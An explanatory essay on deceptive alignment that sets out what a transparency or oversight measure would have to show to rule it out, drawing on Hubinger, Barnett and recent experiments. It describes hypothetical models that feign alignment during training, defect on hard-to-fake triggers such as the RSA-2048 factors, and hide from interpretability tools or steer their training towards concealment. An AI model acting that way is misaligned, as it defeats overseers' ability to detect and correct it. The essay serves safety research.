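# What a transparency measure would have to show to rule out deceptive alignment

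## Deceptive alignment and why good behaviour cannot rule it out

Deceptive alignment is a hypothetical failure of machine learning in which a model has a goal other than the one its developers intended, understands that it is in training, and behaves as they intend so that its own goal will not be corrected. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term. A deceptively aligned model and a model that shares its developers' goal do the same things in training, so good behaviour there cannot show which of the two the developers have.

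Aligned and deceptively aligned models behave well for different reasons, and those reasons lie inside the model. Since behaviour alone cannot distinguish the two, many researchers hope to do so with a transparency measure, meaning any procedure that takes a model's weights, activations or training history and returns a score or verdict about how the model works. This hope depends on the inference that a model that passes the measure is not deceptively aligned.

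### What there is to look at inside a model

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of them. An input, such as a question turned into numbers, passes through the network layer by layer. Each layer combines what it receives with its weights and passes on the result. These intermediate results are called activations. The network computes new activations for each question using the same weights.

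To train a model, developers choose a way to score its outputs, and an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the model's weights to improve that score. For each weight, the algorithm works out whether a tiny increase or decrease would help. It then adjusts all the weights accordingly and repeats the process many times. Nobody writes the resulting program line by line, and the finished weights come with no explanation.

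The simplest transparency measure is a probe. To build one, a researcher runs the model on statements already labelled true or false, records the activations at some layer, and trains a small classifier to predict the labels from them. For a new statement, the probe returns a score, such as 0.93 for "false", and a threshold converts the score into a verdict. More ambitious measures might use the model's weights, or a series of copies saved during training, to produce a description of the mechanism that a person can check. In each case, the output is a claim about how the model works, and someone still has to argue that this claim rules out deceptive alignment.

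Evan Hubinger, lead author on the 2019 paper and now a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, pointed out in a talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, that a deceptively aligned model does not need to store a description of its developers' wishes in its weights. The weights can hold a crude goal, a lot of knowledge about the world and a general ability to plan, and the model can then work out what the training process rewards each time it runs. A search of the weights for a stored instruction to pretend might therefore find nothing, and recorded activations cover only the inputs someone has run.

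### The conditions for deceptive alignment

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on a criterion represented inside it. In this sense, a model's goal is that criterion, whether or not the model has feelings. A bottle cap, their example of something that is not an optimizer, keeps water in the bottle extremely well without searching for anything. A system can therefore do a job well without having that job as a goal. Whether a model has a goal, and which one, depends on its internal structure.

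Their toy case of deception uses a three-by-three grid. A robot starts in the bottom left corner. Training rewards it for reaching the top left corner, A, but the model steering it has the goal of reaching the top right corner, B, in as many runs as possible. There are five runs, and only the first two are training runs. If the robot heads for B in a training run, gradient descent replaces the model's goal with A, so the robot reaches B only once. If the robot goes to A in both training runs, the model keeps its goal and can steer the robot to B in the remaining three. A model that knows these rules and whose only goal is B will therefore steer the robot to A in both training runs.

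Three things have to hold for this to happen, and the forum version of the argument, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, in *Deceptive Alignment*, spells out what follows when one is missing:

1. The goal has to extend across weight updates. A model whose goal covers only the present run has no reason to protect the goal for later, so it goes straight to B and training corrects it.
2. The model has to represent the fact that training selects for some objective, and have some idea of what that objective is. It need not know anything about gradient descent. Without this knowledge it sees no connection between its conduct now and its chances later.
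3. The model has to expect the threat of modification to end, either because training stops or because it can do something to stop it. If it expects no end, it gains nothing by waiting.

The expectation in the last condition can be false. A model that wrongly expects a chance to defect behaves just like one whose expectation is correct.

### Lying and honest error

Deceptive alignment is a different problem from a model saying false things, though people often use "deceptive" for any model that does so. In his talk, Hubinger gives the example of a language model that has seen programmers make the same mistake many times and reproduces the bug when asked to write the function, even if in some sense it could have written the correct version. Hubinger counts that as dishonesty, but the model is not following a plan to deceive. To mark the difference, he borrows an analogy from the researcher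 Ajeya Cotra, in which a child inherits a large company and has to hire someone to run it. Some candidates want to help. Others want to please the child and will tell comforting falsehoods to do it. Deceptive alignment corresponds only to a third group, the schemers, who want the company for their own purposes and act helpful until they have it.

Hubinger treats deceptive alignment as a special case of dishonesty, which is a fair description of the motive. But a model can be deceptively aligned without lying. If training rewards true answers, a deceptively aligned model has every reason to give them, so it might complete training without making any false statements for even a perfect lie detector to catch.

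Honest error is even less like deceptive alignment. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that learns to find the door in mazes where every door happens to be red. The agent may learn the goal of reaching red things. If so, in a maze with blue doors and a red object that is not a door, it will go to the red object. This agent has the wrong goal but hides nothing, so a single test in such a maze can expose it. A deceptively aligned agent that understood it was being tested would go to the blue door until the test ended.

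### What behaviour leaves open

Different goals can produce the same behaviour, even when an agent isn't pretending. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later and that nothing else turns it on. An agent whose goal is to press the button and an agent whose goal is to light the lamp will both press the button as often as they can. A tester can tell them apart by cutting the wire between the button and the lamp. The natural reply to worries about deception is to test models in a similar way, by putting them in every situation testers can think of and watching for lapses in their behaviour.

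Hubinger answered that reply in a 2019 post, *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, with an example he credits to Paul Christiano, who mentored the work. RSA-2048 is a very large product of two primes, taken from a public challenge to find them. Nobody had published the primes when Hubinger wrote. Suppose a deceptively aligned model behaves perfectly unless its input contains these two factors. The model can easily check for them by multiplying two numbers and comparing the result with RSA-2048. Testers have no practical way to trigger the bad behaviour, because they would have to factor RSA-2048 first, so the model passes every behavioural test they can write. If somebody later publishes the factors and they appear in a prompt, the model can tell that the prompt was written after its training, and it stops cooperating.

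The same trick works with any condition that is easier to recognise than to produce, not only the factors of RSA-2048. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, would be even harder to test for, because the tester knows that RSA-2048 has factors but cannot show that such a proof exists. A date is a weaker trigger, since a tester can easily type "2030" into a prompt. A cautious model would get round this by treating everything as a test until it saw evidence too hard to fake. It would miss every real opportunity that came without such evidence, but more and cleverer test inputs still could not rule out deceptive alignment.

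Perhaps this is too exotic, and the realistic danger is a model that misbehaves at random, once in a long while. Here behaviour does carry information, and the post works out how much. Call the model's conduct on a given step acceptable if it does nothing seriously wrong; an honest mistake counts as acceptable. Let p be the unknown chance that any one step is acceptable, and suppose that before training every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely, which is what statisticians call a uniform prior. Training then shows m acceptable steps and no unacceptable ones. The chance of that run, for a given p, is pᵐ, so the updated distribution over p is (m + 1)pᵐ. The chance that the next n steps, in deployment, are all acceptable is pⁿ. Averaging pⁿ over the updated distribution means integrating (m + 1)pᵐ⁺ⁿ from 0 to 1, which gives (m + 1)/(m + n + 1). The chance of at least one unacceptable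 step in deployment is the remainder:

n / (m + n + 1)

If deployment is as long as training, the chance of at least one bad step in deployment is about one half, even after a million flawless steps in training. Reducing that chance to 1% requires training about 99 times as long as deployment, but when many people use a system for a long time, deployment tends to be much longer than training. Hubinger calls the uniform prior conservative, and a developer with independent grounds for thinking random misbehaviour rare can justify a lower estimate. If lasting harm takes two bad steps, its chance is roughly the square of the chance of at least one, a quarter instead of a half. Continuing to train the model while it is in use does not remove the problem, because at some point the model will be able to do things that no later correction can undo.

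All this assumes that the training steps and the deployment steps are independent draws from the same distribution. That assumption fails for a model that adjusts its conduct to whether it is in training, because its m good steps are then evidence only about training. If such a model could find no difference at all between the two settings, its best remaining strategy would be to defect at random, behaving well at each step with some probability p. The chance of getting through training clean and then defecting at least once in deployment is pᵐ(1 − pⁿ), which is largest when pⁿ = m/(m + n). A model that follows this policy and survives training therefore defects in deployment with probability n/(m + n), almost exactly the figure we got by assuming ignorance. So even the coin-flip guarantee requires that deployment look just like training to the model, including the date, and finding out whether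 it does requires looking inside the model.

Behavioural tests are much better at measuring what a model can do than whether it is aligned. Hubinger's reason is that the tester can fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on the task in question. Suppose the tester suspects a model of hiding knowledge useful for biological weapons. The tester fine-tunes it on half of a set of questions and tests it on the other half. If the model is holding back, gradient descent should remove that behaviour, because every deliberately wrong answer lowers the model's score. To resist, the model would have to arrange its own processing so that gradient descent failed to improve it, and Hubinger expects models to be unable to do this until they are well beyond human ability. (Trial-and-error training is less secure, because it can't reward a successful action that the model never tries.) There is no equivalent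 method for alignment, because the question there is what the model would do by default, and training it to give the right answer changes that default.

### What it would mean to rule it out

To rule out deceptive alignment in the strict sense is to make its probability zero. In the useful sense it is to push the probability that a passing model is deceptively aligned below some stated bound. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, shows what that takes. It needs three numbers: the prior, which is the probability of deceptive alignment before the measurement; the miss rate, which is the share of deceptively aligned models that the measure passes; and the false-alarm rate, the share of other models that it flags. Then

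P(deceptive | pass) = prior × miss rate / [prior × miss rate + (1 − prior) × (1 − false-alarm rate)]

With a prior of 10%, a miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, 100 out of a thousand models are deceptively aligned, and 5 of those pass. Of the other 900, 891 pass. The probability that a passing model is deceptively aligned is therefore 5/896, or about 0.56%. The measure has cut the risk by a large factor, about eighteen, but it has not strictly ruled out deceptive alignment. That would require a miss rate of zero, unless the prior was already zero.

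The probability that a model that passes is deceptive depends mostly on the miss rate. If the false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 50%, that probability would only double, to 1.1%. A deceptively aligned model that recognises every test passes every test, so behavioural testing has a miss rate of 100% on such models. A pass therefore doesn't lower the probability of deception below the prior. It may even raise it slightly, because a well-meaning model sometimes fails a test by mistake and these models never do.

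The 10% was only an illustration, and people who have thought hard about the real prior disagree widely. In his talk, Hubinger argued that ordinary training produces deceptive alignment by default, though he called this his best guess and gave no percentage. David Wheaton, a critic of the argument, puts the chance below 1%.

Hubinger's argument assumes training so varied that only a model with a full understanding of what its developers want can score well. An aligned model might have their goal built in, or it might have a pointer to it, such as "whatever these people want". Either way the details have to be right, so gradient descent has to correct a long series of small errors, with each correction improving performance less than the last. The route to deception is shorter because the model can keep a crude goal it picked up early, such as collecting gold coins, and extend it to the distant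 future. It can then use its existing ability to plan to work out that playing along now will get it the most coins in the long run. Hubinger reaches the same conclusion on a rival picture of training, where the route is irrelevant and the simplest adequate model wins, because "gold coins, for ever" is a simpler goal than everything the developers care about. He concedes that pressure for speed would count against a deceptive model, which spends extra computation on working out that it should play along. But he doubts that such pressure is practical, given evidence that the smallest models able to fit their training data generalise badly.

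Wheaton objects to the idea that training would stretch the model's goal further into the future. Gradient descent moves in tiny steps, each of which has to improve the current score. A goal that reaches slightly further ahead than before is still far too short-sighted to make pretending worthwhile, and it distracts from the task, so gradient descent should select against it. The first stage of training, on huge amounts of text, has also already taught the model what it means to follow instructions and respect ethical norms. Later training with human feedback only has to aim the model at these concepts, and any case where its goal and the intended one disagree will correct it while it still has no motive to hide. The estimate covers only this kind of training, and it excludes models that pursue reward directly and manipulate people to get it, which Wheaton regards as a separate danger.

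The main question is whether a model acquires long-range goals before or after training has aimed it at the right ones. Hubinger's argument is weakest in explaining how a model's goal becomes long-range, because the benefit he describes appears once the goal is long-range, and gradient descent has to get there in small steps. Wheaton's is weakest in its assumption that developers will deliberately train models to have long-range goals after a period of shorter tasks. A model whose goals were still slightly wrong when that training began would be well placed to meet all three conditions. Hubinger admits that researchers understand the biases of training poorly, which is a good reason to distrust confident estimates, whether high or low.

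In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, from November 2025, Hubinger judges most current large language models to be "pretty well aligned", which gives Wheaton's side some support. But he is concerned about later systems. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike describes the field as still working "on easy mode", because today's models are not really superhuman. Hubinger agrees that the crucial test will be overseeing systems smarter than people.

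Even without settling the dispute, we can calculate how it affects the standard for a transparency measure. The calculation below holds the false alarm rate at 1%.

| Prior | Chance that a passing model is deceptively aligned, at a 5% miss rate | Miss rate needed to bring that chance down to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 31% | 0.011% (about 1 in 9,000) |
| 50% | 4.8% | 0.10% (about 1 in 1,000) |
| 10% | 0.56% | 0.89% (about 1 in 110) |
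| 1% | 0.05% | 9.8% (about 1 in 10) |

Someone who agrees with Wheaton can accept a measure that misses one in ten deceptive models, but a reader who takes "by default" to mean nine times in ten needs a measure nearly a thousand times better to be equally confident.

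## The conditions a sufficient measure must meet

A transparency measure that examines a finished model has to work even if the model is trying to defeat it. This is a demanding requirement, and Hubinger has proposed looking for precursors of deceptive alignment during training instead. Precursors are properties a model must have before it can be deceptively aligned, such as planning beyond the current task. A model that has only just acquired a precursor isn't deceptive yet, so it has no reason to hide it. If developers check for the precursor throughout training and steer the model away from it whenever it appears, deception may never arise.

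In a 2022 post, mostly written around 2020, Hubinger gives seven conditions that a check of this kind would have to meet. Two concern cost, and each of the other five rules out a particular way a model could pass its checks and still be deceptively aligned.

### Safe, acceptable and approved

The account uses three statements, each of which is true or false of any given model:

- S: the model is not catastrophic, which here means that it is not deceptively aligned.
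- A: the model is acceptable, meaning that it has some chosen property, the acceptability predicate, whose presence should imply S.
- O_A: the overseer thinks that A holds. The overseer is whoever or whatever judges the model with transparency tools, perhaps a team of engineers or another AI system.

S is such a weak kind of safety that even a model that gets every sum wrong satisfies it. Hubinger relies on ordinary training, which rewards good average results, to make the model useful, and uses the check only to exclude the worst case. He assumes nothing about models for which S is false, because such a model may be deceiving whoever examines it. He usually takes A to be myopia, roughly a lack of concern for anything beyond the current task, but the conditions apply to any candidate.

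To illustrate these conditions with an invented example, suppose that models differ only in their planning horizon h, the whole number of days ahead they plan, from 0 to 10. A model is deceptively aligned exactly when h is 7 or more, so S means that h is at most 6. The developers choose A to be "h is at most 3". The overseer cannot see h and relies on a tool that estimates it. The tool's reading is off by at most 1 when h is below 7, but could be anything when h is 7 or more. For a model with h = 9, the reading might be 9 or 0.

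### The two basic conditions

The basic acceptability condition is that A implies S: every acceptable model is non-catastrophic, so no deceptively aligned model has the property. In the example, this holds because no number is both at most 3 and at least 7. The condition concerns only the property, so it would hold even if nobody could measure h. It also allows many harmless models to be unacceptable. In reality, many models that plan far ahead would be harmless, but the condition would still hold as long as no model that plans only a short way ahead is deceptively aligned.

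The basic oversight condition is that S and O_A together imply A. That is, if a model is not catastrophic and the overseer thinks it acceptable, then it is acceptable. A model with h = 4 is safe but not acceptable, and it may give a reading of 3, 4 or 5. An overseer who approved readings of 3 would sometimes approve such a model, so the overseer must demand a reading of 2 or less. Some acceptable models then fail. A model with h = 3 passes only if the tool reads low, and only models with h of 0 or 1 are certain to pass.

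The oversight condition doesn't cover models with h of 7 or more. It applies only when S is true, so an overseer can satisfy it while being completely wrong about every deceptive model. An overseer only has to be competent to be right about a model with no reason to hide. Hubinger limited the condition deliberately, because he thought it unlikely that anyone could build an overseer that was also right about models that understand the tools and are trying to mislead the person using them.

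Three true-or-false statements can combine in eight ways.

| S | A | O_A | Hubinger's name for such models | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | effective | h = 3, reading 2 |
| true | true | false | overseer-disallowed (buffer zone) | h = 3, reading 4 |
| true | false | false | acceptability-disallowed (buffer zone) | h = 5, reading 5 |
| false | false | false | detectable catastrophic (danger zone) | h = 8, reading 9 |
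| false | false | true | undetectable catastrophic (danger zone) | h = 8, reading 1 |
| true | false | true | none: breaks the oversight condition | h = 4 with a reading of 2 |
| false | true | true | none: breaks the acceptability condition | h at most 3 and at least 7 |
| false | true | false | none: breaks the acceptability condition | h at most 3 and at least 7 |

The two conditions leave five kinds of model. Developers want an effective model, which is safe, acceptable and approved. The buffer zone contains safe models that the overseer rejects, either because they lack the property or because the tool misread them. Deceptively aligned models make up the danger zone.

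The overseer approves both effective models and undetectable catastrophic ones. Given a finished model with a reading of 1 and no other information, the overseer cannot tell whether h is 1 or 8. If deceptive models can choose their own readings, the miss rate is 100%, as it was for behavioural testing, and a pass is no evidence against deception. The two basic conditions are therefore not enough, and the overseer must also know how the model was trained.

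### Keeping training out of the danger zone

Each step of gradient descent turns one model into a slightly different one, so a training run traces a path through the space of possible models. If the path never enters the danger zone, an approved model at the end of it can only be an effective one. Hubinger gives three conditions that together keep the path out:

- Safe initialisation: training does not start in the danger zone.
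- The buffer condition: no single step can take a model from the effective space to the danger zone.
- The oversight gradient condition: inside the buffer zone, every step takes the model further from the danger zone.

A training run that meets all three conditions starts outside the danger zone. From the effective space, it can move only to another effective model or into the buffer zone, and from the buffer zone it can move only away from the danger zone. It therefore never produces a deceptive model, so the overseer never has to judge one.

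In the example, the buffer condition limits how much one step may change h. The effective model closest to danger has h = 3. A step of 4 would take it to 7, so steps may change h by at most 3. Suppose one step breaks this limit and takes the model from h = 3 to h = 8, where the tool reads 1. The overseer approves the model both before and after the step, and nothing in the record of readings shows that anything went wrong.

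Suppose instead that the same step happens to produce a reading of 9. The overseer objects, training penalises the high reading, and a few steps later the reading is 1. A deceptive model's reading can fall because its horizon gets shorter or because it gets better at hiding its horizon, so the developers could wrongly conclude that training fixed the problem. Gradient descent favours whichever change lowers the reading faster, and a capable enough model might steer its own training towards hiding. This is why Hubinger counts a deceptive model as dangerous even while the overseer can still detect it. He wants the overseer to object while the model is in the buffer zone, where a lower reading after training can be trusted to reflect a shorter horizon.

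Early success at catching deception can also mislead developers. A model that starts deceiving while still unskilled will do it badly, and the overseer will catch it, perhaps many times. The developers may conclude that they will always get a warning. But a more competent model that turns deceptive later in training may hide it well from the first step, giving them no warning.

If developers defined A as "not deceptively aligned" instead of choosing a separate property, A would be the same as S in the example, with h at most 6. The acceptability condition would then be trivially true, but no step would be safe, because a model with h = 6 could count as effective and a step of 1 would take it into the danger zone. A check for deception itself also shows only that the model isn't deceptive yet. And Rice's theorem, a result about computer programs, rules out a general procedure for deciding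 whether a program will ever behave deceptively.

The oversight gradient condition fails in a run that goes from h = 3 to 5, then 6, then 7. The buffer worked as intended, and the overseer rejected the model twice, but training still moved the model into the danger zone. In the training method Hubinger has in mind, developers include the overseer's estimate that the model is acceptable in the training objective, which in this example amounts to rewarding low readings. Within the permitted error, a model with h = 5 could have a reading of 6, while a neighbouring model with h = 6 has a reading of 5. Moving from the first model to the second would then improve the reading while bringing the model closer to danger. The problem is worse at the edge of the buffer, because a model with h = 6 cannot give a reading below 5, whereas a model with h = 7 might give 0. Training could therefore reward the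 step into the danger zone more than any other available step.

An overseer who is right to within 1 about every safe model can therefore satisfy the basic oversight condition and still push training the wrong way. The gradient condition also requires the overseer to rank neighbouring models correctly by how close they are to danger. People who worry about using A in training are concerned about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once it is a target. Hubinger answers that before the model is deceptive, developers face only ordinary overfitting, which he thinks is solvable. Training exploits accidental errors in the signal, but no opponent is deliberately looking for them. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) gives him some support. In small open models, training against an internal detector left dishonesty readable by a newly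 trained probe. However, a property can stay readable even if training has not pushed it in the right direction.

Safe initialisation fails. The run starts at h = 8 with a reading of 1, and the overseer approves the model throughout.

Nobody could be certain that all five conditions hold, the two basic ones and the three about the path. If developers put the chance that each one fails at 0.2%, the chance that at least one fails is at most 1%, and so is the chance that training produces a deceptively aligned model. At 5% each, the maximum is 25%, which doesn't help someone who already put the chance of deceptive alignment at 10%. The buffer condition is demanding because it has to hold at every step. In a run of 100,000 steps, a one-in-ten-million chance of a jump at each step adds up to about 1%. Hubinger grants that "always" is probably also too strong for the gradient condition, since training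 steps are noisy, but hopes to get close to it.

### What the buffer costs

An overseer who rejected every model would satisfy all the conditions so far, because they would never approve an unacceptable one. Hubinger's last two conditions exclude such solutions by requiring that the method remain competitive, meaning that developers who use it do not fall far behind those who don't.

The performance competitiveness condition requires the best effective model to be not much worse than the best non-catastrophic one. In the example, these are the models with h = 3 and h = 6, and how much the developers lose by excluding h = 4, 5 and 6 depends on the tasks they have. Suppose they have a hundred tasks, ten for each plan length from one to ten days, and a model can do any task within its horizon. The best non-catastrophic model can do 60 of them and the best effective model can do 30, so the check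 halves the number of tasks the developers can do safely. If instead 90 of the tasks need plans of three days or less and 5 need plans of four to six days, the best non-catastrophic model can do 95 and the best effective model can do 90, a loss few developers would mind.

A model with h = 10 could do all the tasks, but Hubinger leaves deceptive models out of the comparison. If deceptive models are better at the tasks, no way of training this class of models can safely match their performance, and developers must either accept worse performance or find a different class of models.

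Developers must trade off performance against the width of the buffer. A wider buffer lets training take larger steps safely, but it also rules out more safe models.

| Choice of A | Reading the overseer must demand | Largest safe change in h per step | Safe horizons given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| h at most 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 to 6 |
| h at most 3 | 2 or less | 3 | 4 to 6 |
| h at most 5 | 4 or less | 1 | 6 |
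| h at most 6 | any reading will do | 0 | none |

In the last row every safe model is acceptable, so the oversight condition holds whatever readings the overseer approves. In this example, the largest safe step always equals the number of horizons given up. Real models won't fit this exact rule, but the tradeoff is general. Developers can use a permissive predicate if they can show that training changes a model only slowly. Otherwise, they have to forbid many harmless models to be safe.

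A can also be too specific. A predicate that described exactly how the model should work would be easy to defend, but it would limit developers to training models they already know how to specify, and they use machine learning because they don't know how to specify what they want.

The training competitiveness condition requires that adding the overseer not make training much harder. If one check takes as long as one training step, checking after every step doubles the training time, and checking after every ten steps adds a tenth. But the overseer cannot intervene between checks, so with a check every ten steps, those ten steps together may change h by at most 3. Hubinger concludes that a good predicate should need as few answers from the tools as possible, and that those answers should be as simple as possible.

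### Prevention or detection

The reasoning behind the path conditions goes back to an argument in 2019, when the researcher Matthew Barnett wrote a post explaining why he didn't share the growing optimism he saw about using transparency tools to catch deceptive models.

Barnett imagines an overseer about as intelligent as the model. The overseer cannot make sense of raw weights, so a transparency tool first turns the model into a readable description. The description must be short to be easier to understand than the weights, so it has to leave things out. Barnett's example is a network that recognises cars and contains a branch that checks whether the scene is dark. The branch might just help the network cope with poor light, or the model might have worked out that it will be used at night and misbehave whenever the scene is dark. A tool that lacks information about when people will use the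 model has no basis for treating the branch as important, and leaves it out. The overseer would have understood the danger at once if the description had included the branch. A deceptive model that understands the tool can arrange for its worst parts to be left out in the same way.

Barnett argued that to know which branches to keep, a tool would need to understand the model's situation as well as the model does, and that such a tool might as well judge directly whether the model is deceptive. He therefore suspected that a checker trained end to end to detect deception would do better than an overseer who relies on a tool's descriptions. He gave the example of a network trained to tell fake pictures from real ones. If the network sees only a report on strange shadows and bad lighting, a forger can fool it by getting just the shadows and lighting right. He admitted that his proposal has a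 large gap, because nobody can train a human overseer end to end.

Hubinger conceded that once a model is fully deceptive and working out how to fool the tools, there is little hope of detecting it. If developers have to be able to tell whether any model they are given is deceptive, "you've already lost". He wanted to use the tools earlier, to guide training so that it never produces such a model. A model must stop being myopic before it can become deceptive, and at that point it isn't yet trying to trick anyone, so an overseer who notices the change can prevent it from becoming deceptive.

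Barnett thought "already lost" was probably false unless the model was much smarter than the overseer, but he accepted that monitoring the model throughout training would make any guarantee much stronger. Rohin Shah, who summarised the exchange for his newsletter on alignment research, agreed with Hubinger, provided that deception develops gradually. He also asked Barnett where the deceptive models used to train a checker would come from, and why a checker trained on those examples would work on real deceptive models.

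In the example, Barnett is right when h is 7 or more, while Hubinger relies on what happens when h is below 7. Their disagreement about finished models matters less than it seems, because a developer who can prevent deception doesn't need to win Barnett's contest, and one who can't must answer Shah's question. The main question is therefore whether real training has the small steps, frequent checks and safe start that Hubinger's reply assumes.

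### Whether real training keeps to the path

Gradient descent makes small changes to the weights, but the buffer condition limits changes in what the model is like. Hubinger points out that if a tiny change in weights can sometimes produce a very different model, the condition becomes very hard to meet. In the example, developers can make each adjustment to the weights as small as they like and still have no proof that h won't go from 3 to 8 in one step. He also notes evidence that very large models learn in relatively few steps, which would mean that each step changes the model more.

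The essay *deep deceptiveness* gives a reason to expect jumps. As a model learns general ways of thinking, they tend to recombine in whatever way is useful. If deceiving people would in fact serve the model's objectives, some combination will produce deception, although none of the skills in it looks deceptive alone. A model might learn to plan, to predict what people will notice and to avoid obstacles, all for good reasons, and become deceptive when it first puts them together. The essay supports this with a story it calls made-up, which shows how a jump could happen but not how often jumps would happen. The argument is a stronger objection to some predicates than to others. A tool that inspected skills one by one would find nothing wrong, but a tool that measured how far ahead the whole model plans might detect that horizon lengthening, if it did so over several steps.

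A little experimental evidence bears on whether internal warnings precede bad behaviour. In emergent misalignment, a model trained further on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in unrelated ways. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) looked for a shift in the models' internal representations that would reliably predict when this begins and did not find one. The representations drifted back and forth throughout training, whether the model was becoming more aligned or less. If deception arrived in the same way, an overseer who watched for a general shift would have no buffer. In the same experiments, though, the bad behaviour depended on superficial features of the training data, so there may have been no deep change to detect. The experiments also did not involve models that were pretending to be aligned. For now, the results are a reason not to assume that a buffer will be visible,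 but only weak evidence that none exists.

Developers need money to check a model frequently, and they need to know how frequent is enough. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* described developers saving copies of the model as it trains and using an old copy that they trust to help oversee the new one. They check before n steps have passed, where n is the smallest number of steps in which the new model could become able to fool the old one. For example, if h can rise by at most 1 per step, a model at 3 needs at least four steps to reach 7, so n is 4 and a check every three steps is enough. When a check finds a fault, the developers use binary search to find where it first appeared in the saved copies, which takes about ten examinations for a thousand copies. They then retrain from the copy just before the fault in a way that avoids it.

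Going back has an advantage over pushing back because it doesn't rely on gradient descent to repair a model that has gone wrong, but it does depend on n. The post argues that the guarantee need only hold along paths that training can take, which is less demanding than a guarantee for every possible model. But to know n, developers must know how quickly a model on those paths can learn to deceive. An estimate based on earlier, less capable models will probably allow too much time, for the same reason that early success at catching deception is misleading.

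Current proposals for checking models during training are much coarser than this. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. This requirement could make developers pause and check the model, but people can review such documents at only a handful of points in a run, with a great many training steps in between.

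The safe start is the easiest of the three conditions to meet. A network that begins with random weights almost certainly meets it, because a deceptive model has to understand that it is in training, and random weights encode no such understanding. Hubinger considers one exception, based on a conjecture about deep learning. If the trained network is already present as a small part of the random one, training could amplify a deceptive part that was there from the start. He finds this unlikely because that part would need knowledge of the training process that it has had no chance to acquire.

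However, developers who want to make a language model safe usually fine-tune a pretrained model, which has already learned from an enormous amount of text, rather than starting from random weights. Hubinger names this as a case in which safe initialisation could fail. The pretraining text includes a good deal about how developers train AI systems and about AI systems that deceive their developers, so the model may already know about the training process, which is one of the three things deceptive alignment requires.

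That text also affects how models act. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained four models of 6.9 billion weights each that differed only in their training text about AI. They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios and asked it to choose between two actions, such as making a successor loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. On the main set of scenarios, the model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. The rate fell to 31% with most discussion of AI filtered out, and to 9% with about 1% of added documents in which AI systems behave well. All four models then went through the same further training for safety and helpfulness. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the one trained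 with the added documents did so 9% of the time.

These models are not deceptively aligned. A deceptively aligned model would choose the aligned action if it suspected a test, so even the 9% figure does not show that a model is safe. But the experiment is evidence against treating a pretrained model as a neutral starting point, because pretraining left dispositions that varied with the text, and ordinary fine-tuning did not erase the differences.

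Safe initialisation is the one condition that the choice of A cannot help with, and the evidence for it has to come from somewhere other than the overseer's verdict. If the overseer checks the pretrained model before fine-tuning in the example, the tool gives a reading of 1, and the developers still cannot tell h = 1 from h = 8. Developers might show that the pretrained model is too weak to plan or to understand its situation, but that argument gets weaker with each more capable generation of models. Or they could start the checks at random initialisation and continue them through pretraining. This option is much sounder, but it would require a lot of computation, since pretraining usually takes most of the computing power that goes into a model. Hubinger's original agenda proposed a scheme of this second kind, which starts with a model too simple to deceive anyone and checks it throughout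 training.

Even then, correcting a model early helps most if the correction lasts. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* defines path dependence as how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of its training. Small changes early in training can make a large difference to the final model when path dependence is high. When it is low, training tends to produce much the same model whatever path it takes, so a model that the overseer has steered away from the danger zone once will drift back towards it. The overseer's penalty then has to change which model training produces and stay in place until training ends.

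If the conditions aren't met for one training method, developers can also try another. Hubinger suggested in *Monitoring for deceptive alignment* that even demonstrating the precursors of deception, without deception itself, could help them choose. Suppose they found that training on human feedback often produced deceptive models and that pretraining followed by careful prompting did not. They could then switch to the second method, and they would want its likelihood of producing deception to depend as little as possible on whatever went wrong with the first.

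## Which property to measure

In the example, we stipulated that short planning horizons are safe. Developers of a real model have to choose a property to measure and justify the choice. They might look for deceptive thought as it occurs, a precursor of deception, or the model's objective. Building tools that measure any of these well is a separate problem, so suppose for now that the tools are perfect. Even then, a result is useful only if it implies that the model is not deceptively aligned.

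### Deceptive thought as it occurs

The most direct target is the reasoning itself, in which a model concludes that it is in training and that behaving well will protect its goal. If the model reasoned this way on every input, a perfect detector would need only one input to find it. But a model could also adopt good behaviour as a policy and reconsider it only occasionally. If it reconsiders on one input in a thousand, at random, a perfect detector run on 500 inputs has a 61% chance of missing the reasoning, and one run on 5,000 has a 0.7% chance. Testing on more inputs makes a miss unlikely in this case, but it doesn't help if the model reconsiders only when it sees something testers cannot show it, such as the factors of RSA-2048.

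A model that has no deceptive thoughts now may develop them later. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes suboptimality alignment, in which a model acts as intended only because of a flaw in its reasoning or a gap in its knowledge. For example, a model that wants gold coins forever might work honestly because it wrongly believes that its developers will pay it in coins for doing so. Then it reads an article about how developers retrain models, realises that they would remove its interest in coins if they knew about it, and from then on only pretends to be aligned. A perfect detector would have correctly passed this model the day before it read the article, because it was not yet deceptively aligned.

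An overseer can rely on such a verdict only by knowing what the model would do in every situation it will meet in use, including situations that other AI systems might create to make it deceptive. Developers can give the model extra information and thinking time before they test it, which should expose a model that would become deceptive after reading one more article. But as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, nobody can yet test how an AI would behave if it were much more intelligent, or if someone had invented nanotechnology. Developers could also keep the detector running while people use the model, but they would then have to catch a deceptive model after it appears, which is the contest Hubinger wanted to avoid.

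### Deception built from harmless steps

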